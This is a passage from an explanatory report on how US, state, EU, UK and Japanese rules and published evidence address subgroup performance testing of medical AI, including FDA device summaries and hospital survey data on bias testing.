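The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which includes most AI that analyses medical images. Companies must obtain the agency's authorisation before selling most of these products. American device law requires evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but sets no general requirement for separate results by sex, age and ethnicity.

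The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is more specific. It recommends that companies:

- use data that reflects the patients for whom they intend the device, and explain any important differences
- report performance for relevant subgroups, for example by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease
- check whether results vary between hospitals and types of equipment
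- tell users about known limitations and groups that the data represents poorly
- plan how to monitor performance after launch.

The guidance includes an example model card that companies could use to give users this information. If companies followed the guidance, the FDA would receive most of what the expert frameworks recommend for internal and external testing. But FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies, whether it is a draft or final. A recommendation can still affect what companies submit, because reviewers can ask for subgroup results they consider necessary to judge safety and effectiveness. Reviewers do not have to reject a device because its performance differs between groups, and the public sees only a summary of the evidence.

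In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper creates no duties for developers. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency asked for comments on the technology's "unique risks" and its promise for patient care.

Much clinical software never reaches the FDA. A law of 2016 excludes decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

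1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

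The fourth condition is hard to apply to machine learning, because a doctor may see which facts went into a score without being able to check how the model combined them. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, relaxing its approach to some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. Tools that only handle administration, such as scheduling, are also outside device review. They can still affect care, as the double-booking algorithm showed.

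Many of the decision support tools in health record systems therefore fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For these tools, HTI-1 is the federal rule that places a fairness duty on the developer. Once it ends, the main federal protection will be Section 1557, which places the duty on the hospital.

### State laws

Some states have their own laws on medical AI, which vary in purpose. Since January 2025, California has regulated AI that health insurers use to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Insurers must ensure that the tool does not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and must apply it fairly and equitably. State regulators can inspect the tool. The law does not require subgroup evaluation, but an insurer would struggle to show that it applies the tool fairly without comparing decisions across groups.

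Texas took a narrower approach in an AI law that came into force in January 2026. The law forbids developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a difference in effects is not enough on its own to prove that intent. A developer whose model unintentionally performs much worse for one group would therefore probably not break the law. The law also does not require testing for such gaps.

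### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it under EU device law before sale. This includes most diagnostic software. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device, including emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services.

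Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people they intend the system to be used on. They must examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance.

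A developer could check its data without comparing the model's results across patient groups, but other parts of the Act make this difficult. The technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for specific groups of intended patients as well as overall, which requires some form of subgroup evaluation. The Act comes closer than American law to making such evaluation compulsory, but it lets the developer choose the groups and measures and sets no limit on how much performance may differ between groups.

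Hospitals may get less information than regulators. The technical documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess products, while the instructions for users must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Hospitals that control the data going into a high-risk system must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The body that assesses a medical device under EU device law also checks any AI in it against the AI Act's requirements, so developers do not need two separate approvals and can keep a single set of documents. Device law requires clinical evidence for the intended patients, but it has no list of duties on bias equivalent to the AI Act's.

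None of the Act's high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission wanted to give companies more time because the technical standards for compliance were late.

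The Act's future role in medicine is also uncertain. In December 2025, after manufacturers had complained of overlapping rules, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would remove medical devices from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements. The EU could then add AI requirements through device law. If lawmakers adopt this change without equivalent duties on bias, Europe will lose its clearest legal basis for subgroup evaluation of devices.

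### May developers use data on ethnicity?

Privacy law can restrict the data that developers need to compare results by ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of certain sensitive data, including ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so European developers can compare men with women, or older with younger patients, without a separate legal basis for using those characteristics. They still need one for the health records themselves.

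The GDPR's exceptions include a patient's explicit consent, scientific research with safeguards, and some public health purposes, such as ensuring the quality and safety of medical devices. The exception that covers a company's routine fairness test can depend on the country and the project, and a cautious lawyer may advise against collecting ethnicity data at all.

Article 10 of the AI Act therefore adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. It has strict conditions:

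- The developer cannot do the job effectively with other data, including artificial or anonymised data.
- The developer limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects it with current security methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer does not pass the data to anyone else.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of its storage period if that comes first.
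- Records explain why the sensitive data was necessary.

Some of these conditions are poorly suited to routine evaluation. A developer who deletes ethnicity data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on passing data to others also makes it harder for an outside laboratory to repeat the test.

In its original form, the exception covers developers of high-risk systems but not hospitals that use them. The November 2025 proposal extended it to organisations that use AI and to systems outside the high-risk category, which would help hospitals carry out local evaluations. But the sensitive data that the exception permits them to use may not have been collected. National health databases in France, for example, do not record ethnicity, so a developer there would have to find another source.

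British law is clearer. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use some sensitive data, including ethnicity and health, to monitor whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. They may not use this exception to make decisions about a particular person, and they must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. American federal law has no general ban on recording race for fairness tests, so developers there are more likely to face missing or unreliable records than a legal ban.

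### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. In Great Britain, regulations from 2002 require manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as they intend, but do not require results by sex, age or ethnicity. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

Concern about pulse oximeters during the Covid-19 pandemic led the government to commission an independent review of equity in medical devices. A panel chaired by the public health researcher Margaret Whitehead examined AI, optical devices such as oximeters, and scores that estimate disease risk from a person's genes. It made 18 recommendations in its report, published in March 2024.

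The panel wanted developers to be open about how diverse, complete and accurate their data are, and wanted regulators to have long-term funding to keep their guidance current. It also urged the NHS to favour equitable devices when buying, which could influence companies even without a new law.

The government broadly accepted the review's findings and said the MHRA now asked companies applying for approval of new devices to describe how they would address bias. This gives companies a reason to consider bias before launch. But a description of a company's approach is weaker evidence than a table of results for each group, and the request sets no standard for the device to meet.

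The Equality Act 2010 separately requires NHS organisations to give proper consideration to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity when they make decisions, including decisions about what to buy. An NHS trust can use this duty to justify asking a supplier for subgroup results, but the Act does not specify what evidence is enough.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, had helped lead STANDING Together, which recommends that developers report results for every group at risk. The commission can recommend making such reporting compulsory in the UK, but only the government and Parliament can change the law.

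## Do published studies and authorised devices report results by patient group?

Most do not report results by patient group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 published studies that tested radiology AI products on the market. Only 77 gave results by sex, age or ethnicity together with the number of patients in each group. The public summaries of FDA-authorised devices contain such results even less often, but they omit so much else that they are weak evidence of what companies have tested.

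Most reviews count only whether a document describes the patients in a test, such as how many were women, and not whether it gives the tool's performance for each group. The two are easy to confuse, but a paper can state that 12% of its patients were Black and still give a single sensitivity for everyone, which leaves readers unable to tell how well the tool works for Black patients.

### Research papers

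In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 23 widely cited papers from 2013 to 2023 on models that predict cardiovascular disease, and 22 from 2021 to 2023 on models that predict severe illness or death from Covid-19. None used a formal fairness measure such as equalised odds. The team had expected more from the Covid-19 papers, because researchers wrote them when fairness measures were already well known.

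This result understates how often the papers evaluated performance by group. Rountree and colleagues also found it "somewhat common" for authors to compare performance across groups, such as the AUC in men and women, though authors rarely discussed what a difference meant for fairness. Such a comparison is a subgroup evaluation even if the authors don't call it one. Rountree and colleagues do not report how many papers made one, and their sample represents influential models rather than typical ones.

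Rountree and colleagues partly attribute the lack of fairness measures to a lack of diverse data. Only 14 of the cardiovascular papers and 10 of the Covid-19 papers had any data on race or ethnicity, and one Covid-19 paper assumed that all its patients were White. In a cardiovascular study of more than nine million records, over 85% of patients were White or had no recorded ethnicity. But even 5% of nine million is 450,000 people, so scarce data cannot fully explain the lack of fairness measures for models built on very large databases.

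*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of AI for recognising standard views in fetal ultrasound scans, found that 11 of 78 studies (14%) compared accuracy between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than five percentage points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Teams that suspected a problem may have been more likely to check for one, so the proportion of all such models with gaps this large could be lower. Still, the results suggest that the other 67 teams had good reason to check. No team had decided in advance how large a gap it would accept.

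Reviews of narrower fields sometimes find no reporting on fairness. *Artificial intelligence for patent ductus arteriosus*, on a heart defect in newborns, found no study that mentioned it. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* covers seven studies, none of which described existing health inequalities between social groups, although the TRIPOD+AI guideline recommends doing so. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation*, which covers 13 studies of chronic lung disease, lists fairness assessment among the poorly reported items. These samples are small, but the omission recurs across fields that have little else in common.

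Eye research does somewhat better at describing patients. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* reviewed AI papers published from 2020 to 2023 in highly cited eye journals. It found that 58.6% reported patients' sex or gender and 35.8% their race, ethnicity or ancestry. More than 80% did not discuss the limits of their data on race, ethnicity or ancestry.

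### Has reporting improved?

Authors who follow the TRIPOD+AI guideline, published in April 2024, should report results for key subgroups, so the guideline could have changed practice. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts of orthopaedic AI papers from the 18 months before the guideline with those from the 18 months after.

| What the abstract reported | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
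|---|---|---|
| Which performance measures the authors used | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of patients and of outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Results with confidence intervals | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The study does not test the guideline's fairness items, and one person scored the abstracts without reading the full papers. Many of the later papers were probably under way before the guideline appeared. Still, the figures for confidence intervals are discouraging, because readers need these intervals to judge any result from a small group.

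Guidelines of this kind tend to spread slowly. Singh notes that authors were still following PRISMA, the equivalent guideline for systematic reviews, incompletely seven years after its publication. Authors follow a guideline more closely when journals require a completed checklist than when journals only endorse the guideline. In 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, a review of 92 studies, found that journals did not require authors to follow TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, or CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Of the 55 studies it scored against TRIPOD, 20 met the standard.

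Walston and colleagues measured the trend over a longer period, using studies published from 2010 to late 2024. The odds that a study described its patients by sex, age or ethnicity rose by about 6.5% a year. The odds that it gave results by group rose by an estimated 3.9% a year, but the margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Reporting of results by group may be improving slowly or not at all.

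Among eye research studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, authors reported race and ethnicity significantly more often in 2021 than in 2022 or 2023.

### What the FDA's public summaries contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most of the AI devices it authorises. For about 97% of these devices, companies use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 510(k) route does not always require a clinical study.

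*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes an early count by the health news outlet STAT. Of 161 AI products authorised between 2012 and 2020, seven had public documents that gave the racial make-up of the study population, and 13 had public documents that gave a breakdown by gender.

The usual baseline is *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed the documents for 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 25 documents (3.6%) gave patients' race or ethnicity, and only six gave any information on their social or economic circumstances. According to the abstract, 81.6% did not give patients' ages.

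None of these figures concerns performance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for that. It examined 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, almost the same set. Sixty summaries (8.7%) gave performance separately for at least one patient group. Of these, 49 did so by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index and one by skin tone.

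Lin and colleagues also report that only 31 summaries gave demographic characteristics. This seems to contradict the 60 that gave results by group, since a summary that gives results for women also shows that the test included women. Lin and colleagues sort these 31 by their share of ethnic minority participants, so they are probably the summaries that gave racial composition. If so, the figure is close to the 25 that Muralidharan and colleagues found.

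More recent device summaries describe patients more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had summaries that gave patients' race or ethnicity, one more than Muralidharan and colleagues found among all devices up to 2023. The increase is probably real, though different teams did the counting. It may have begun before 2024, because the earlier count combines nearly three decades of devices. The 2025 study did not count how many summaries reported results by patient group.

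In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices, of which 505 had a clinical performance study. They report how many of these had information on "sex subgroups" and "age subgroups". These figures probably show who took part rather than results by group, because according to their methods, they recorded whether the summary gave baseline characteristics for those groups.

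A research letter in *JAMA* covered 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The researchers searched FDA summaries and journal articles but found no information about the training or validation data for 12 of the devices, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*.

### Labels that do not mention children

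Another team, led by Grzegorz Zapotoczny, examined whether the approved uses of 952 devices mention age. *Study: AI-enabled pediatric medical devices rare* (Craven, 2026) reports that 42 devices (4.4%) were specifically indicated for children and 102 (10.7%) were labelled for all ages. Another 565 (59.3%) did not specify an age. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) adds that only 12.9% of the devices for patients under 22 used the age ranges the FDA recommends.

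These facts describe what device labels report, not what developers tested. A device whose label gives no age may work well in children or may never have been tested on them, and a children's hospital cannot tell which from the label.

Requiring clearer labels could have a drawback. The FDA took a median of 162 days to review devices with a paediatric indication, compared with 134 days for others. An editorial published with the study warned that, without help for developers, a disclosure rule could lead companies that now say nothing about age to label their devices as unsuitable for children. Such labels would at least be honest about the missing evidence, but they would not give children better tools.

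### The device counts compared

| Source | Devices | Description of patients | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, up to 2023 | Any characteristic 22.1%; race or ethnicity 3.6% | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, up to July 2023 | 4.5%, probably racial composition | Any group 8.7%; sex 7.1%; age 5.4%; race or ethnicity 2.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study, up to August 2024 | Sex 28.7%; age 23.2% | Not clearly counted |
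| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 168, all from 2024 | Sex 43.5%; race or ethnicity 15.5% | Not counted |
| HMP Global Learning Network, on the *JAMA* letter | 24 for dementia | No information on the datasets for 12 devices | Not counted |
| Craven, on paediatric labels | 952, up to June 2024 | Not counted; 59.3% of labels gave no age | Not counted |

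The percentages from Windecker and colleagues look higher partly because they exclude devices without a clinical study. Of all 903 devices, 16.1% had information on sex and 13.0% on age.

All these counts stop in 2024, so they cannot show whether the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, which recommends reporting results by subgroup, has had any effect. Newer counts cover other topics, not results by subgroup. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, but recorded how companies described their algorithms and what kind of study they cited. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers devices listed by December 2025 and is about registered trials.

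### A missing result does not mean a missing test

A company may have tested its device by sex and ethnicity and given the FDA the full results, but left them out of the public summary. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that summaries may omit some of what a company submitted, though they expect them to include most safety and efficacy data. The study of 1,357 devices also reports that it may miss tests that manufacturers run internally and never disclose.

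The summaries also often omit more basic information. Only 166 of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave the device's sensitivity, and 323 did not describe the study design. Muralidharan and colleagues found no sample size in 62.8% of the documents they reviewed. A summary that omits the overall sensitivity is unlikely to give the sensitivity for women, even if the company has measured it.

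Some devices had no clinical results to break down by patient group. Windecker and colleagues found 218 submissions stating that no clinical performance study had been done. Other devices have no sensitivity to report because they do not detect disease. Of the 24 dementia devices, 20 measure the volume of brain structures instead, though their measurement errors could still differ by age or sex.

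The counts are therefore good evidence of what companies publish, but not of what they test. This difference matters to a hospital choosing a device only if the supplier will share unpublished results on request.

The FDA holds the submissions that could answer this question, and it could publish how many contained results by sex, age and ethnicity without revealing any company's secrets. A survey of manufacturers would also help, but the surveys of developers described earlier reached mainly academics.

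### Journal articles about commercial products

Journal articles provide some of the information missing from FDA summaries. In the dementia study, FDA summaries described validation data for two devices, and journal articles did so for 10. The articles reported patients' age for eight of those 10 devices and sex for seven, but did not report race or ethnicity for any.

The review by Walston and colleagues is the largest of this kind, covering 252 products from 142 manufacturers. Only 52 of the products, about a fifth, had a published study that gave both results and patient numbers by group. Even for the most studied product, the chest X-ray tool Lunit Insight CXR, only 16 of 34 studies reported results for at least one patient group.

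Missing data does little to explain why so few studies report results by sex. Excluding studies of organs such as the breast or prostate, 366 of 453 studies recorded how many patients were men and women, but only 59 of those gave results for each sex. The other 307 had the information needed to do so. Missing data explains more of the gap for ethnicity, because only 45 of the 545 studies recorded it, and eight of those gave results by ethnic group.

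Some authors may not have reported results by patient group because their groups were too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 published datasets for tools that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays were probably too small to compare men and women. But small studies can still be useful if their authors publish the numbers for each group, because other researchers can then combine the numbers across studies.

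Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about as likely as others to report results by patient group, and so were studies whose authors had ties to the manufacturer. The estimates are imprecise, and the odds of sponsored studies reporting these results could be anywhere from half to nearly twice those of other studies. These findings don't support the idea that companies routinely publish subgroup results in journals but leave them out of FDA summaries.

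Journal articles are also an incomplete record. Regulators do not require companies to publish their submitted evidence in journals, and Walston and colleagues suspect that leading journals have little interest in studies that only check an existing product. The review covers only radiology, and a single researcher did the search and selection.

### How bad could an unreported result be?

When a paper gives only an overall sensitivity, readers can still work out the worst possible result for a group. It occurs when every patient whom the tool misses belongs to that group:

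**lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/(group's share of the cases)**

Walston and colleagues apply this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients on average. If women also made up 47% of the cases, sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%.

The range is much wider for small groups. Asian patients typically made up about 14% of patients in the datasets that recorded ethnicity. If a group supplies 14% of the cases, a tool could miss all of that group's cases and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. This is very unlikely, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out.

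### Europe, Australia and Japan

The FDA's record looks poor partly because it publishes more than other regulators. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) looked for AI products that analyse eye images and are authorised in the European Union, Australia or the United States. It found that only the FDA had published details of the main trials behind its decisions.

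The review found 36 products, 35 of them authorised in the EU and 11 also registered in the UK. Most were designed to detect diabetic eye disease. Seven had no published study of their performance. For the other 29, the review found 131 studies with 192 datasets, of which 52% reported patients' ages, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity. These figures describe the patients in the data. The review did not count how many studies reported results by group. Authors with links to the manufacturer wrote 61% of the studies.

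In Japan, companies must supply a package insert with basic information about each device. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the inserts for all 20 radiology AI products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. No insert reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases, with no description of the patients.

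Some of the same inserts gave results for other kinds of subgroup. Three gave separate results for different makes of scanner. Of the 12 products that companies had tested with doctors using them, at least six had results by the doctors' experience or specialty. These companies were able to publish subgroup results, but did not do so by patient group.

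## Do hospitals test the AI they use for bias?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it for bias. In the 2024 national survey, 57% of them said they had tested all or most of their models on local data, and 17% said they had tested some or few. But these are hospitals' own answers to a loosely worded question, so they probably overstate how many hospitals have done a subgroup evaluation that could find a gap.

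### The survey

The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, adds a questionnaire on information technology to its annual survey, with funding from ONC. It sends the questionnaire to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks for it to be completed by the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. The association first included questions about predictive AI in 2023.

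Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyse survey responses from non-federal acute care hospitals in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, an ONC brief. The response rate was 58% in 2023 (2,547 hospitals) and 51% in 2024 (2,253 hospitals).

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent. Both teams therefore gave more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that rarely answered. This corrects for differences in size or location, but not for hospitals ignoring the questionnaire because they had little to report about AI.

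The survey defines predictive AI as models that classify patients or give them a risk score, such as sepsis alerts and forecasts of missed appointments. The definition includes older formulas such as APACHE IV. The uses it listed in 2023 and 2024 did not include reading medical images, so the answers are weak evidence about FDA-authorised imaging devices.

### Two figures for the same year

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published the first national results in *Health Affairs*. Of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65% used predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. In September 2025, Chang and colleagues used the same survey and put the share that had tested for bias in 2023 at 73%.

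The two teams counted different answers. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models, or that they did not know.

| Share of models tested for bias | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 44% | 57% |
| Some or few | 29% | 17% |
| Any | 73% | 74% |
| None, or don't know | 27% | 26% |

The 44% in *Health Affairs* matches the first row, and other work supports this reading. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) describes the earlier result as the share of hospitals that tested "consistently". Everson and Nong both worked on the *Health Affairs* study. Huang and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey separately and found that 45% had tested all or most of their models for bias.

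The 44% therefore does not mean that most hospitals using predictive AI had never tested any of it for bias. The share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed, while the share testing most of their models rose by 13 percentage points, so comparing the 44% with the 74% would exaggerate how quickly testing spread.

Part of that rise may be due to differences in which hospitals replied each year. The source attributes are very unlikely to have caused it, because hospitals answered the second survey between April and September 2024, and developers did not have to supply the attributes until January 2025.

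### From AI users to all hospitals

The percentages above exclude hospitals that do not use predictive AI. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it, so about 40% of all hospitals had tested all or most of their models for bias (57% of 71%). In 2023, the share was 29% (44% of 66%).

Chang and colleagues also report that 21% of users in 2024 did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias. Since 74% had tested at least a few, only about 5% can have answered "none". Of every 100 American hospitals in 2024, then, roughly:

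- 40 had tested all or most of their predictive models for bias
- 12 had tested some or few
- 15 did not know
- 4 had tested none
- 29 did not use predictive AI.

Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose models run outside the health record system, which raised the share of hospitals using models to 76%. Of these, 52.9% had tested most or all of their models for bias. That is 40% of all hospitals, almost the same as the national figure above.

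Their analysis also found that 46.7% of users tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Another 32.6% did none of these checks for most of their models. This group includes hospitals that tested only some models and apparently those that did not know, so the figure does not show how many users test nothing.

More respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias (21%) than whether it had tested for accuracy (15%). Another department may have done the testing without telling the respondent. But if a chief information officer does not know whether a test took place, its results have probably had little influence on which systems the hospital buys or keeps.

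No newer figures on testing have appeared. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. It reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 69% used predictive AI, but not how many tested it for bias. The American Hospital Association did ask hospitals about bias testing in 2025. It also asked what share of their AI tools they had training data and test result information for, and whether the people using the tools could see that information. Those answers would help to judge ONC's claim that hospitals made little use of the source attributes.

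When the results appear, they may not be directly comparable with those from earlier years. The share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their record system seems to fall from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. This more likely reflects changes to the 2025 questionnaire, which separated built-in models from others and added new answer options, than hospitals switching off their models.

### Which hospitals test less?

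Chang and colleagues break the results down by type of hospital. A critical access hospital is a small, remote hospital with at most about 25 beds, and a system is a group of hospitals owned or managed together. The last two columns give the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models for bias.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2023 | Tested for bias, 2024 |
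|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 45% | 60% |
| Rural | 56% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 47% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 38% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% |

Independent hospitals made almost no progress between the two surveys, while hospitals in systems improved by 16 percentage points, so the gap between them grew from 16 points to 31. About 11% of all independent hospitals both used predictive AI and had tested most of it for bias, compared with 53% of all hospitals in systems.

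Part of this gap may come from the wording of the question, which counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". If a health system tests a model only at its largest hospital, all its other hospitals can also answer that they have tested it, even though some of them may treat very different patients.

The high figures for for-profit hospitals could also come from a few chains each giving the same answers for many hospitals. That would fit the for-profit results, which are identical for bias and accuracy in both years. If this is the explanation, the 83% reflects the practice of a small number of companies.

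Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that had built their own models. Nong's team attributes the second finding to the overlap between the skills needed to build a model and to test one. Hospitals may also skip testing because of its cost or because it isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

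In 2023, 79% of hospitals that used models had some from the supplier of their record system, and 24% had no others. Nong's team found less local testing among hospitals that relied on these models. Yet Chang and colleagues found that customers of Epic, the leading record supplier, tested more than other hospitals in 2024 (64% against 45%). Both findings can be true, because Nong's team compared hospitals by who built their models, while Chang and colleagues compared them by record system. The Epic comparison also does not adjust for hospital size, money or membership of a hospital system, so it does not show that Epic's software encourages testing.

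Hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to report testing than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as low-risk. Nong told Tradeoffs (*Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias*, 2025) that these tools worried her more than clinical ones. A model that predicts who will pay can lead hospitals to send some patients to debt collectors sooner. Double-booked patients may get only five minutes with the doctor and stop coming.

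These uses are also growing fastest. Among hospitals that use AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

Nong does not think the results point to major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality and legal teams that oversee clinical care. That oversight is more reassuring about conspicuous errors than about performance gaps, which are hard to notice case by case.

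Hospitals with little money face what Nong calls two bad choices. They can use AI tools they cannot check, or go without tools that might help their patients. She suggests that regional centres could help them test AI. Similar centres gave technical help to American hospitals and clinics that could not afford their own experts during the move to electronic records.

### What counts as a test for bias?

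The American Hospital Association's questionnaire (2026) includes one example to explain bias, in the same wording as the earlier surveys: "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". False positive parity means the false positive rate is the same in each group.

A hospital could follow this example exactly and still overlook a dangerous gap. Suppose a sepsis alert wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis in both group A and group B, but finds 90% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B. The alert would pass because its false positive rates are equal, even though it misses patients with sepsis four times as often in group B.

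The question specifies little else. A hospital that compared patients with and without diabetes can answer yes without having looked at sex, age or ethnicity. The test may be several years old, and the smallest group may have contained only three cases. "Most models" can mean two out of three or 40 out of 60. A hospital that found a large gap and did nothing gives the same answer as one that found a gap and withdrew the tool.

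Some hospitals that report testing their AI for bias may have too few patients to do so reliably. Among critical access hospitals that use predictive AI, 47% reported testing all or most of their models for bias. Suppose such a hospital has 25 beds, 60% of them are occupied on an average day, and patients stay for four days. It would admit about 1,400 patients a year. If 3% of them develop sepsis and a tenth of those belong to a minority group, the hospital would see about four minority cases a year. It would need roughly 25 years to collect the 100 cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Only a hospital that belongs to a system could use pooled data instead.

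The staff time needed for testing supports the same conclusion. If over half of all users tested most of their models for bias, many of those tests must have taken much less work than Stanford's 115-hour audits.

The person who answers a survey for a hospital may not know how its AI was tested. Chang and colleagues asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and 66% of hospitals named a dedicated AI committee, 60% named department leaders and 55% named a senior executive such as the chief information officer. So in many hospitals, the person who usually answers the survey is not among those responsible. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one responsible party, which could mean that oversight is thorough or that each party leaves the work to another.

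Hospitals also have a reason to give their trade association a flattering answer, especially when a federal agency funds the survey. Nong's interviews at 13 academic medical centres, conducted before the national data were available, were less favourable. Only four centres had made equity a priority, although academic centres are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Oversight ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving machine learning to a single person who decided what to use. Thirteen centres are too few to estimate a national rate, and governing AI with equity in mind is not the same as testing it for bias. But the contrast suggests that the survey figures are closer to an upper limit than to a count of careful evaluations.

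Some hospitals may also have tested for bias without reporting it. Nong told Tradeoffs that people misread "bias" as personal prejudice, when it means that a tool does not work for everyone. A team that checked whether its model worked as well for patients over 55 as for younger ones may have considered this an accuracy test and not reported it as a bias test.

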